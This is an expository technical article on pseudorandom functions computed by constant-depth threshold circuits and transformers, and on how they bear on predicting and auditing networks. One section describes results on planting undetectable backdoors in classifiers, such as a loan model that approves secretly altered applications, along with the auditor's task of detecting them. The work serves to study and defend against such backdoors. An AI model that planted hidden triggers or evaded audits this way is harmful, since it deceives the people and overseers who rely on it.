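# Pseudorandom functions and planted backdoors in constant-depth threshold circuits

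## Fixed-depth networks as threshold circuits

A constant-depth threshold circuit is a network of simple units arranged in a fixed number of layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a set threshold and 0 otherwise. Researchers have studied single units like this since the 1940s, at first as a model of the nerve cell. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the resources needed to solve them, later adopted circuits of such units as a model of neural networks.

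Cryptographers have since used a few layers of threshold units to build two things that bear on AI safety. One is a pseudorandom function, a keyed function that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from a truly random function without the key. The other is a backdoor, a secret that lets its holder change a network's output at will and that no polynomial-time inspection can find. Both constructions rest on unproved assumptions.

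### Gates, depth, size and wires

*Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* (Kane and Williams, 2015) defines a threshold gate, the basic unit of a threshold circuit, by real weights w₁, …, wₙ and a threshold t. On inputs a₁, …, aₙ, each 0 or 1, the gate outputs 1 exactly when w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ ≥ t.

The three-input majority gate has three weights of 1 and a threshold of t = 2. On the inputs 1, 0, 1 the sum is 2, so the gate outputs 1. On 0, 0, 1 the sum is 1, so it outputs 0. Raising the threshold to 3 turns the gate into AND, and lowering it to 1 turns it into OR. A gate with a single input, weight −1 and threshold 0 is NOT.

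A single threshold gate cannot compute parity, even on two inputs. Parity outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, the gate would need w₁ ≥ t and w₂ ≥ t to accept the inputs with a single 1, and t > 0 to reject the all-zero input. But then w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t > t, so the gate wrongly accepts (1, 1).

Two layers of threshold gates are enough to compute parity. For three inputs, the first layer has three gates, with outputs T₁, T₂ and T₃, which test whether at least one, at least two and at least three of the inputs are 1. The second layer is one gate that tests whether T₁ − T₂ + T₃ ≥ 1, which is true when the number of 1s is 1 or 3 and false when it is 0 or 2. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from an input to the output, here 2. Its size is the number of gates, here 4. Its wires are the connections, here nine into the first layer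 and three into the second.

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so computing a function on strings of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. The class TC0 contains the functions computed by families of threshold circuits with constant depth and size at most polynomial in n. These include parity, which a depth-2 circuit with n + 1 gates can compute, as well as multiplication, division and sorting. Restricting the circuits to NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs gives the smaller class AC0, whose circuits cannot compute parity or count the ones in their input.

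### From neurons to gates and back

A neuron in a feedforward network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant b called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result. If the activation is a step function, which outputs 1 for values of zero or more and 0 otherwise, the neuron is a threshold gate with t = −b. A layered network of such neurons on binary inputs is therefore a threshold circuit. Its depth is the number of layers, its size is the number of neurons, and each nonzero weight is a wire. In *Every Layer Counts*, Safran (2026) describes threshold circuits as essentially feedforward networks with threshold activations.

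*Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) warns that theorems about threshold circuits do not automatically transfer to real networks, which have real-valued inputs and outputs and continuous activations instead of steps. On binary inputs, however, a ReLU network can compute or conceal anything a threshold circuit can. ReLU, the most common activation, leaves positive numbers unchanged and sends negative ones to zero. If s is the weighted sum at a gate with threshold t and whole-number weights, then ReLU(s − t + 1) − ReLU(s − t) equals 1 when s ≥ t and 0 when s ≤ t − 1. For the majority gate, this is ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2), which takes the values 0, 0, 1, 1 as s goes from 0 to 3. Every gate on binary inputs has an equivalent with whole-number weights, so a ReLU network can reproduce the whole circuit with two neurons per gate and one hidden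 layer per layer of gates. The equivalence does not extend to non-binary inputs. At s = 1.5, for example, the ReLU version of majority outputs one half.

### Transformers inside TC0

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, reads a sequence of n tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers at each position. In every layer, attention gives each position a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, with weights that depend on the vectors. A small feedforward network then transforms each position's vector separately. The number of layers does not depend on n.

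*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that one forward pass of such a model can be computed in TC0, provided that every intermediate value fits in O(log n) bits. The proof uses lookup tables. A function of c log n bits, for constant c, has only n^c possible inputs, so a polynomial-size circuit can include one AND gate for each input and combine the gates' outputs with OR gates, for a total depth of 3. Attention scores, quotients and the feedforward step each act on a few values of this length, so a lookup table can compute each one.

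The sums over all n positions are too wide for a table, but threshold gates can add n numbers in a constant depth s. Each transformer layer takes three tables and two sums, which gives it a depth of 9 + 2s. A transformer with d layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d, where the first 3 is the depth needed to look up the input tokens.

The tables keep the proof short but make the circuit enormous. A table for two positions of 100 bits each would need 2²⁰⁰ rows, so the theorem is not a practical method for converting a real model. It describes how circuit size grows as n becomes large. It also covers only a single pass, not the whole run of a model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back, which takes many passes, each depending on the one before. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states the result under the same conditions: fixed depth, context of polynomial length and logarithmic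 precision.

Uniformity is a further condition, on how the circuits for different input lengths are related. If they can be wholly unrelated, someone could build into the circuit for length n the answer to whether the n-th computer program ever halts, and the family would "solve" a problem that no algorithm solves. A uniform family rules this out because one simple algorithm must write down the circuit for any n. Merrill and Sabharwal's circuits are uniform in this sense, since an algorithm with O(log n) bits of memory can print them. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extends the result to polynomially many bits of precision and a stricter uniformity condition, so a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even with this extra precision.

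### TC0 inside padded transformers

A transformer's computations lie in TC0, which puts an upper bound on what it can compute. Carrying a cryptographic construction over from circuits to transformers requires the converse, that a transformer can imitate any given circuit. This is difficult because a circuit may have n⁵ gates, while a transformer reading n tokens has only n positions to work in. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal solved this by building a transformer that evaluates any TC0 circuit when the input includes the circuit's description alongside the data. Work published in 2025 showed that blank filler tokens can replace the description.

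London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, supply the room with pause tokens, meaningless filler symbols such as "..." appended to the input. They assign one filler token to every gate of the circuit and one to every wire, and write the wiring diagram into the positional encodings, the numbers that tell a transformer where each token stands. Two transformer layers then do the work of one circuit layer:

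1. Each wire token attends to the token at the wire's source and copies its value.
2. Each gate token attends equally to its own incoming wire tokens, which gives it the average of their values, and its feedforward network compares that average with the gate's threshold.

The three-input majority gate takes four filler tokens, three for wires and one for the gate. On inputs 1, 1, 0 the gate token receives the average 2/3, and on 1, 0, 0 it receives 1/3. The feedforward network outputs 1 whenever the average exceeds 1/3. To simulate a gate with m inputs, the transformer must distinguish averages that differ by 1/m. Since m can be polynomial in n, this takes on the order of log n bits of precision. With a constant number of bits, the transformer can no longer count, and London and Kanade show that it computes exactly AC0.

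Two more papers prove the same result under different conditions. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, translate TC0 into logical formulas with majority quantifiers and use nᵏ padding tokens to store every assignment of values to k variables. Their model uses an idealised attention that averages over only the highest-scoring positions, but the same weights work for every input length. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that with polynomial padding and at least logarithmic precision, the type of attention and the width of the vectors do not affect the complexity class.

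| Result | Precision | Uniformity | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022: transformers stay inside TC0 | O(log n) bits | Circuits printable in logarithmic memory | None needed |
| Chiang: the same ceiling | Up to polynomially many bits | Stricter still | None needed |
| London and Kanade: transformers compute exactly TC0 | O(log n) bits, vectors of logarithmic width | Logarithmic memory for both transformer and circuit, or no condition on either | Polynomially many pause tokens |
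| Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025: exactly TC0, with averaging attention | O(log n) bits | One set of weights for all lengths | Polynomially many tokens |
| Svete and colleagues: exactly TC0, at any width up to polynomial | From O(log n) to polynomially many bits | Logarithmic memory | Polynomially many tokens |

Without padding, fixed-depth transformers may not match TC0 exactly. Svete and colleagues conjecture that unpadded transformers of realistic proportions cannot compute some functions in TC0, but nobody has proved this for logarithmic precision. For every function in TC0, however, some fixed-depth transformer with enough filler tokens computes it.

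Practical models round their activations to 16 or even 8 bits regardless of input length, which *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls a fundamental mismatch with the models in most proofs. Strictly, constant precision limits a model to AC0. But input lengths in practice are finite too, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, so London and Kanade treat a 32-bit model as having logarithmic precision at any realistic length. Rounding only the stored weights does less harm than rounding the activations, since in their construction the model keeps its expressive power as long as the activations and the threshold comparisons in the feedforward network remain precise enough.

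### Two kinds of access, and what an auditor might want

How much an observer can learn about a network depends on the kind of access they have. An observer with query access, also called black-box access, can only supply inputs and see the outputs. An observer with weight access, also called white-box access, has the full description of the network, including every weight.

A predictor is a procedure that outputs the network's answer on a new input without running the network. This definition applies whether or not the network has a hidden property. An auditor is a procedure that checks the network for such a property, here mainly a backdoor.

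Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, illustrate the danger with a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company keeps a key. With it, the company can alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan. Testing the classifier on a sample of ordinary applications tells the bank nothing, because altered applications almost never turn up by chance. The bank could set its auditor any of three tasks:

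- Judge the model. The auditor receives a classifier and must say whether it came from honest training or from the backdooring procedure.
- Find a trigger. The auditor must produce an application, or a change to one, that sets the backdoor off.
- Flag a given input. An application arrives, and the auditor must say whether this particular one activates a backdoor.

An auditor who could find and recognise triggers could also judge whether a model has a backdoor. No similar implication connects judging models with flagging altered inputs. A bank that cannot tell whether its classifier is clean might still notice something wrong with a particular application, because the attacker must submit the altered input to use the backdoor.

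Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, focus on flagging trigger inputs, partly because Goldwasser and colleagues had already built backdoors that defeat attempts to tell whether a model is backdoored. They define the task as a game. The attacker picks a function f, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and then picks a second function that disagrees with f on the trigger but agrees with it almost everywhere else. The defender, who can see the weights, receives either f with a random input or the second function with the trigger, and must say which.

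### What "under a hardness assumption" means

No one can yet prove unconditionally that any of these tasks is hard for every efficient algorithm. A proof that pseudorandom functions exist would also show that P does not equal NP, and far weaker statements about threshold circuits have remained unproven for decades. Kane and Williams were the first to prove that some explicit function needs more than linearly many gates at depth two, and their bound is only about n^1.5. In August 2026, Safran still listed as open whether any larger constant depth allows exponentially smaller circuits than depth three.

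Cryptographers therefore prove conditional statements. They pick a problem that has withstood long effort and show that anyone who could break the construction efficiently could use the same method to solve that problem efficiently. "No efficient auditor finds this backdoor, under the assumption that factoring is hard" means that such an auditor would double as a factoring algorithm. Four assumptions do most of the work:

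- Factoring: given the product of two large random primes, no efficient algorithm finds the primes.
- Decisional Diffie-Hellman (DDH): in a suitable cyclic group with generator g, an observer who sees gᵃ and gᵇ for secret random a and b cannot efficiently tell gᵃᵇ from a random element of the group.
- Learning with errors (LWE): given many linear equations in a secret vector, modulo a number q and each with a small random error added, no efficient algorithm recovers the secret. Without the errors, schoolbook elimination would do it.
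- One-way functions: there is some function that is easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can invert on random inputs. This is the weakest of the four, since each of the other three implies it.

Whether all four still stand is a matter for a later section.

### The claim

The claim to test is that some fixed-depth networks have no predictor or auditor that needs materially less computation. Whether it is true depends on how one interprets four of its terms.

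"Some" could mean that one such network exists, that most networks drawn from a certain family qualify, or that networks people actually train do. Even if a network exists, training may not find it. For example, parity on n bits takes only n + 1 gates at depth 2, but when London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers on it with only the final answer as feedback, the models never did better than chance.

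In cryptography, a computation counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time. A tenfold speedup doesn't change that classification, but it would matter to a company with a large computing bill. A theorem that rules out polynomial-time shortcuts for outsiders may therefore not rule out a tenfold speedup for someone who holds the weights.

Anyone using the term "predictor" has to specify whether it gets query access or the weights, whether it chooses its inputs or receives them at random, and whether it must be right every time or only slightly more often than chance.

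And "auditor" could refer to any of the bank's three tasks, with either kind of access.

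## Pseudorandom functions and prediction without the weights

An outsider with query access can try to predict a network's answers to new queries by fitting a model to its past answers. If the network computes a pseudorandom function (PRF), no efficient fitting method predicts noticeably better than tossing a coin.

### The game that defines a PRF

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali introduced pseudorandom functions in the mid-1980s. A family contains one function fₛ for each n-bit key s. Each function maps n-bit inputs to a single bit, and anyone who knows s can compute it efficiently. The definition is a game between a referee and an observer, which can be any efficient algorithm:

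1. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, it picks a random key s and puts fₛ in a sealed box. On tails, it fills the box with a truly random function, whose value on each input comes from a separate coin toss.
2. The observer sends inputs to the box one at a time and sees each answer before choosing the next input.
3. The observer outputs "PRF" or "random".

The observer's advantage is the probability that it outputs "PRF" when the box holds fₛ, minus the probability that it does so when the box holds a random function. The advantage is 0 for an observer that ignores the box and 1 for one that is always right. The family is pseudorandom if every efficient observer's advantage is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse polynomial as n grows.

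*Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) contrasts this with a weak PRF, where the observer sees the function's values only on independent, uniformly random inputs. A weak PRF can reveal its whole key to an observer that chooses its inputs. For example, we can change a weak PRF on n particular inputs so that the i-th input returns the i-th bit of the key. Random inputs almost never land on these n points out of 2ⁿ, so the result is still a weak PRF, but an observer that queries those points learns the key in n queries.

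### Random, incompressible and pseudorandom

There are 2ⁿ keys of n bits, but 2^(2ⁿ) functions from n bits to one bit. For n = 10, there are 1,024 keys, while the number of functions has 309 digits. A PRF family therefore contains only a tiny fraction of all functions.

A function is incompressible if it has no description much shorter than the full table of its 2ⁿ values. Incompressibility is a property of the function itself, unlike randomness, which describes how the function was chosen. Nearly all functions are incompressible, because fewer than 2^(2ⁿ − 10) descriptions are more than ten bits shorter than the table, which is enough for less than one function in a thousand. Every member of a PRF family, however, has a very short description, consisting of its key and the program that uses it. With 128-bit inputs and keys, the table has 2¹²⁸ entries, while the key takes up 16 bytes and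 the program is small.

The same difference applies to predictors. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (Oliveira and Santhanam, 2016) shows by counting circuits that no small circuit agrees with almost any truly random function on noticeably more than half of the inputs. A PRF does have a small circuit that agrees with it on every input, the one with the key built in, but that circuit is hard for an outsider to find. So a network can be simple even if it is impossible to predict from outside, and failing to find a simpler model is no evidence that none exists.

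### How a predictor breaks a PRF

Leslie Valiant, who founded the theory of efficient learning, pointed out in 1984 that no efficient algorithm can learn a PRF from its values, as Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, recounts. The proof turns any successful learner into an observer that wins the game. Suppose a learner queries a function from the family and then outputs a predictor h that is right on 60% of all inputs. The observer can use it as follows:

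1. Run the learner, pass each of its queries to the box and return the box's answers. The learner finishes and outputs h.
2. Draw 1,000 fresh random inputs and compare h's prediction on each with the box's answer.
3. Output "PRF" if h is right at least 550 times, and "random" otherwise.

If the box holds fₛ, h is right about 600 times, with a standard deviation of 15.5, and reaches 550 about 99.9% of the time. If the box holds a random function, its value on any input the learner did not query is a random bit independent of everything the learner saw. Then h is right about 500 times, with a standard deviation of 15.8, and reaches 550 only about 0.1% of the time. With 128-bit inputs and a billion queries, the chance that a given test input repeats one of the learner's queries is below 1 in 10²⁹. The observer's advantage is about 0.998, so the family is not pseudorandom.

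If the learner reaches 60% accuracy in only one run out of ten, the advantage is still about 0.1. For a learner that is right only 51% of the time, 100,000 tests with a cut-off of 50,500 give roughly the same error rates as before. In general, detecting an edge of γ over guessing takes on the order of 1/γ² tests, so polynomially many tests can detect any edge of 1/nᶜ. If the PRF is secure, no efficient learner has such an edge. The proof doesn't exclude exponentially small edges, but these would be useless for prediction.

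The argument works for any learner and any h that the observer can run efficiently. The learner can choose its own inputs because the observer can query the function on any input. For a weak PRF, the same proof covers learners that receive random examples, and the observer holds back 1,000 of them for the test.

The key has to be random, because for any single network there is a trivial "learner" that ignores its data and outputs a copy of that network stored in its code. The theorem is therefore about a family of networks. If we choose an efficient learner before drawing the key at random, the learner has only a negligible chance of getting a noticeable edge.

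### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a decision tree or a short list of rules, fitted to the outputs of a complicated model to explain or replace it. A surrogate is one possible h in the proof above, so if a network computes a PRF, no efficient fitting procedure produces a surrogate, interpretable or not, that is right on noticeably more than half of random inputs.

For decision trees, the conclusion is stronger, because for all but a negligible fraction of keys, no small tree predicts a PRF with 51% accuracy. Servedio's survey includes an algorithm by Gopalan, Kalai and Klivans that queries an arbitrary function and, in time polynomial in a given tree size, finds a predictor almost as accurate as the best decision tree of that size. If small trees predicted the PRF with 51% accuracy for more than a negligible fraction of keys, the observer could use this algorithm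 to find predictors nearly as good and win the game.

Interpretable models can also be hard to learn. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) shows that small decision trees are hard to learn from random examples, assuming that LWE resists even subexponential-time algorithms. The same is true of juntas, functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. The algorithm of Gopalan and his co-authors avoids this obstacle by choosing its inputs. An outsider who can only observe a network on random inputs may be unable to recover the function it computes, even if that function is a small decision tree.

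### Hardness of learning threshold circuits

Learning theorists call a learner proper if it has to output a model of the same kind as its target, and improper if it can output any efficient program. Some hardness results apply only to proper learners. Servedio gives the example of formulas that are an OR of three ANDs. Learning these properly is hard because a proper learner could be used to decide whether a graph can be coloured with three colours, which is an NP-complete problem. An improper learner can learn them by outputting an AND of many small ORs. The PRF argument applies to improper learners too, as the claim about predictors requires.

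Kearns and Valiant were the first to prove hardness of this kind for constant-depth threshold circuits, using public-key encryption instead of PRFs. Anyone can use a public key to encrypt any number of messages of their choice, and each ciphertext paired with its message is a labelled example of the secret decryption function. If a learner could predict decryptions from these examples, an eavesdropper could use it to read other people's messages.

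Decryption usually takes many sequential steps, so Kearns and Valiant did most of them in advance and included the results in the input. In a toy example with modulus 55, 2 is encrypted by cubing it to get 8, and 8 is decrypted by raising it to the secret power 27, modulo 55. The circuit receives the list 8, 9, 26, 16, 36, in which each number after the first is the square of the one before, modulo 55. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, the circuit only needs to multiply the first, second, fourth and fifth entries, and 8 × 9 × 16 × 36 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 55. A threshold circuit of constant depth can multiply a list of numbers like this. Anyone can compute the squares without the secret, so including them does not make the function easier to learn.

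The inputs in this proof are encrypted messages together with their successive squares, and are far from uniformly random. Klivans and Sherstov later proved a similar result for depth 2, where an AND gate combines polynomially many threshold gates, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard. Such a theorem shows that without assumptions about the data, a class of threshold networks can contain cryptographically hard prediction problems. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, it does not show that practical networks are unlearnable.

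Kharitonov proved in 1993 that constant-depth threshold circuits remain hard to learn even when the learner chooses its queries and is tested on uniformly random inputs. Naor and Reingold then built PRFs from five layers of majority gates, using a method that the next section explains. They assume that it is hard to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time learner can predict these circuits' outputs, even with chosen queries and uniformly random test inputs.

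### Why AC0 is easier

In 1989, Linial, Mansour and Nisan published a much faster learner for AC0, which allows only AND, OR and NOT gates. If we write any circuit's output as +1 or −1, the function it computes is a weighted sum of parities, one for each subset of the input bits. Each parity's weight is the average, over all inputs, of the function's value times that parity, so a learner can estimate it from random examples.

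Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved that for an AC0 circuit, almost all of the squared weight lies on subsets whose size is at most a power of log n. Their algorithm estimates only those weights, adds up the weighted parities and predicts the sign of the total. For depth d and error ε, it takes time n^O((log(n/ε))^d). This is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Any PRF in AC0 can therefore be broken in quasi-polynomial time.

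This algorithm fails on threshold circuits of depth 2. These circuits can compute the parity of all n inputs, which has all its Fourier weight on a single subset of size n that the algorithm never examines. That alone doesn't make threshold circuits hard to learn, because an algorithm designed for parities can find the parity by solving linear equations. The evidence that threshold circuits are hard to learn comes from the PRFs.

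Quasi-polynomial time can also be very long. With n = 1,000 and depth 3, (log₂ n)³ is about 1,000, so the formula gives roughly 1,000 to the power 1,000 before any constants. Kharitonov showed that no learner can do much better, even with queries, if factoring random Blum integers takes more than some subexponential amount of time. On that assumption, AC0 has no polynomial-time learner either. London and Kanade showed that constant-precision transformers compute exactly AC0, so the quasi-polynomial algorithm applies to those models too.

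### When the absence of PRFs implies learning

If a class of circuits has an efficient learner, it contains no PRFs. Oliveira and Santhanam proved a converse, so that a class either contains PRFs or has a learner, but never both. Their theorem holds under specific conditions:

- The circuits have polynomial size and belong to one of seven standard classes, which include AC0, TC0 and general Boolean circuits.
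- The learner can query the function on inputs of its choice, and its accuracy is measured on uniformly random inputs.
- Learners and observers are non-uniform, so their circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated.
- The PRFs are exponentially secure: even observers of size 2^O(n) have an advantage of at most 1/10.

If the class has no such PRFs, then for every ε > 0 and every k, learning circuits of size 2^(n^ε) predict every function in the class with error at most 1/nᵏ.

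The proof treats PRF design as a two-player game. One player picks a probability distribution over functions in the class, and the other picks an observer to tell them from random functions. If every distribution has an observer that succeeds against it, then by the min-max theorem of game theory a single randomised observer, the universal observer, succeeds against all of them. To learn an unknown function f, the learner uses f to build a family of functions with far fewer inputs, each simple enough to stay in the class. The universal observer can tell this family from random functions, and a known reconstruction procedure converts that ability into an approximation of f. The min-max theorem proves that the universal observer exists but doesn't provide an efficient way to construct it, so the result is non-uniform.

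Oliveira and Santhanam also found that small improvements on brute force lead to very large ones. Suppose a learner for one of these classes has an edge of only 1/nᵏ over guessing and runs in time 2ⁿ/n^ω(1), which is faster than exhaustive querying by more than any polynomial factor. Then, for every ε > 0, the class also has a high-accuracy learner that runs in time 2^(n^ε). This result doesn't need non-uniformity.

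For TC0, this means that if the class of polynomial-size threshold circuits resists subexponential learning, it must contain exponentially secure PRFs. The theorem leaves open what happens between polynomial and subexponential time, so a class could have neither a PRF of the required strength nor a polynomial-time learner. AC0 is such a class if Kharitonov's assumption holds.

### Shallow ReLU networks

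The results above concern circuits with binary inputs. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) extended them to ReLU networks with real-valued Gaussian inputs and exact labels.

Chen and colleagues started from Daniely and Vardi's method for turning a hard binary function into a real-valued network. The network converts each real input to a bit according to its sign. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't jump from 0 to 1 at zero, and inputs close to zero produce values that are neither. A second part of the network detects such inputs and subtracts a large number, so the final ReLU outputs 0. Anyone with a labelled binary example can give its bits random Gaussian magnitudes and work out the new example's label without knowing the function. A learner for the real-valued network would therefore also learn the binary function.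 Daniely and Vardi needed three hidden layers in total, and Chen and colleagues reduced this to two.

Chen and colleagues proved three results with this approach. One is unconditional but covers only statistical-query learners (such as noisy gradient descent), which receive averages over the data to limited precision rather than individual examples. The other two cover all polynomial-time learners but rest on cryptographic assumptions. One of these two uses learning with rounding (LWR), a variant of LWE that rounds numbers instead of adding random errors.

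Chen and colleagues note that an efficient algorithm can learn networks with one hidden layer from queries. But Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) proved in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that learning them from random examples is hard if the labels contain a small amount of Gaussian noise.

| Result | Hidden layers | What the learner receives | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
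| Chen and colleagues | 2 | Averages of limited precision | None |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 | Random examples with exact labels | LWR is hard even in quasi-polynomial time |
| Chen and colleagues | A larger constant | Exact answers to any queries | DDH or LWE |
| Li, Zadik and Zampetakis | 1 | Random examples with slightly noisy labels | A continuous version of LWE |
| Qian | 2 | Random examples with exact labels | Worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers |

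Qian's result is the most recent. The key is a vector s of N numbers modulo a prime q, and each input is a matrix M of such numbers, drawn uniformly. The function multiplies M by s modulo q and applies a fixed integer matrix. It then divides by q, rounds down, and adds the results modulo q. Dividing the sum by q gives a label between 0 and 1. The first hidden layer does the rounding, and the second reduces the sum modulo q.

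Always guessing the average label gives a mean squared error of about 1/12. Suppose a polynomial-time learner could, for every key, reduce the error to 1/100 in at least two runs out of three. Qian proves that such a learner would yield a quantum algorithm for solving lattice problems in the worst case. The learner can be a quantum algorithm and can output any predictor that a classical computer can run efficiently. But it receives classical random examples, so the theorem doesn't cover learners that use quantum examples or quantum queries.

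Earlier proofs that derived the hardness of LWR from LWE for polynomial-size q had to set the parameters according to the number of examples. Qian's single family of networks works for any polynomial number of examples. The proof checker Lean has verified the reduction from lattice problems to these pseudorandom labels.

The networks are polynomial in size but far too large to build. At a security parameter of 126, Qian's formulas give a q above 2⁴⁶⁴ and more than 2¹¹⁰⁰ input numbers. Qian expects a more careful analysis to reduce these sizes. Under the lattice assumption, the theorem establishes that the class of two-hidden-layer networks has no general polynomial-time learner, but it does not yet establish anything about networks of practical size.

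### What a slower or better-informed learner can do

The cryptographic results in this section apply only to efficient learners. A learner with unlimited time can test every key and keep those that fit the data, and it needs very few examples. In Qian's family, a wrong key gives the right label on a random input with probability exactly 1/q. After N + k examples, the chance that any wrong key fits them all is below 1/qᵏ.

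Suppose a one-bit PRF has a 128-bit key, and each wrong key matches a random example half the time. Then the chance that some wrong key fits all of 138 examples is less than one in a thousand. Trying every key at 10¹⁸ keys per second would still take about ten trillion years, whereas a 40-bit key would take about a microsecond. The examples almost certainly contain enough information to identify the key, so the protection depends on the key's length and on there being no shortcut to the search.

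The hardness of prediction also depends on hiding the intermediate steps. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) studies a single threshold gate that runs repeatedly and adds each output to its own input. Such a gate can reproduce any threshold circuit with s gates in O(s²) steps. If the learner is given only the final answers, learning is hard, assuming one-way functions exist. If it is also given every intermediate output, each step becomes a labelled example for one threshold gate, which is easy to learn, and the learner can predict the final answers in polynomial time.

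In an experiment that used ReLU instead of the threshold, Magen and colleagues trained one neuron on an image classifier's internal activations, without access to its weights. The neuron agreed with the classifier on about 99% of test images. An outsider who obtains a network's internal values is therefore in a much stronger position than the adversary in the PRF game, who sees only inputs and outputs, and someone who has the weights also has the key.

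## How a fixed number of threshold layers computes a pseudorandom function

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali built the first PRFs from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns one random string into two strings that look random and independent. Their function starts from the key and applies the generator once for each input bit, keeping the first string if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Each step uses the previous result, so the depth of the computation grows with the input length.

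*Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions* (Naor and Reingold, 2004) gives a function with a similar security proof in which all these steps merge into two long multiplications. Threshold circuits can multiply a list of numbers in constant depth, so the function is in TC0.

### The Naor-Reingold function

The function uses powers of a number g modulo a prime P. These powers repeat after Q steps, where Q is a large prime that divides P − 1, so exponents matter only modulo Q. The key is a list of random numbers a₀, a₁, …, aₙ modulo Q. On an n-bit input x, the function is

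f(x) = g^(a₀ · ∏ aᵢ) mod P,

where the product includes only the aᵢ with xᵢ = 1.

A toy example uses P = 23, Q = 11, g = 2 and the key (3, 2, 5, 7). The input 101 selects a₁ = 2 and a₃ = 7. The exponent is 3 × 2 × 7 = 42, which is 9 modulo 11, and the output is 2⁹ = 512, which is 6 modulo 23. The input 111 gives the exponent 210, which is 1 modulo 11, so the output is 2.

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
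|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent mod 11 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Output | 8 | 12 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The output 18 appears twice because 5 × 7 equals 2 modulo 11. A random function from eight inputs to eleven values would also repeat at least one value with probability about 97%. When Q has hundreds of bits, an efficient observer has a negligible chance of seeing a repeat.

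The outputs are elements of a group of size Q, not strings of bits, so Naor and Reingold include a random hash function in the key and apply it to the output. This gives about half as many random-looking bits as Q has.

### Why the outputs look random

We can compute f(x) by reading the input one bit at a time. We start with h = g^a₀. If xᵢ is 0, we leave h unchanged, and if it is 1, we raise h to the power aᵢ. In the toy example with input 101, h starts at 8, becomes 8² = 18, stays at 18, and then becomes 18⁷ = 6, all modulo 23. Over all inputs, these values form a binary tree in which each h has two children, h and h^aᵢ.

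Each branching relies on the DDH assumption. If h = g^b for a random b, then under this assumption the pair (g^b, g^(aᵢb)) looks like two independent random elements, even to an observer who also sees g^aᵢ. The branching therefore acts like a pseudorandom generator, turning one random element into two that look random. Anyone who knows aᵢ can easily compute the second element from the first, but an outsider would have to solve the Diffie-Hellman problem.

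All the branchings at one level of the tree use the same aᵢ, whereas DDH is about a single pair. We can extend it to many pairs as follows. Suppose we have g^a, g^b and g^c and want to know whether c = ab. For random d and e, we can compute a new pair with exponents b′ = bd + e and c′ = cd + ae. Then c′ − ab′ = d(c − ab). If c = ab, then c′ = ab′. If not, d(c − ab) is uniformly random because Q is prime, so b′ and c′ are independent. By choosing new d and e each time, we can turn one DDH challenge into as many pairs as we like, either all real or all random.

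To chain the levels together, let Hⱼ be a function that assigns an independent random group element to every j-bit prefix and then processes the remaining bits with the real exponents. H₀ is the Naor-Reingold function, and Hₙ is a truly random function. If some observer can tell H₀ from Hₙ with advantage ε, we can use it to attack DDH:

1. Pick j at random from 1 to n, and choose aⱼ₊₁, …, aₙ at random.
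2. Turn the DDH challenge into a supply of pairs, as above.
3. Run the observer and answer its queries. Give each new prefix of j − 1 bits its own pair, and reuse that pair if the prefix comes up again. Take the pair's first element if xⱼ = 0 and the second if xⱼ = 1, then apply the later exponents for which the input bit is 1.
4. Output the observer's verdict.

The observer queries Hⱼ₋₁ if the challenge is real and Hⱼ if it is random. The n differences between neighbouring functions add up to ε, so the attack has an average advantage of ε/n. For 128-bit inputs, an observer with advantage 1/2 would give an attack on DDH with advantage 1/256. The factor of n lost here doesn't grow with the number of queries, unlike the loss in the proof for Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali's function.

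The proof depends on the choice of group. If the powers of g included every nonzero number modulo P, DDH would be false. An observer can efficiently check whether a number is a square modulo P, and g^(ab) is a square more often than a random element is, because it is a square whenever g^a or g^b is. In a subgroup of odd prime order every element is a square, so this test cannot distinguish g^(ab) from a random element.

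### Two products in constant depth

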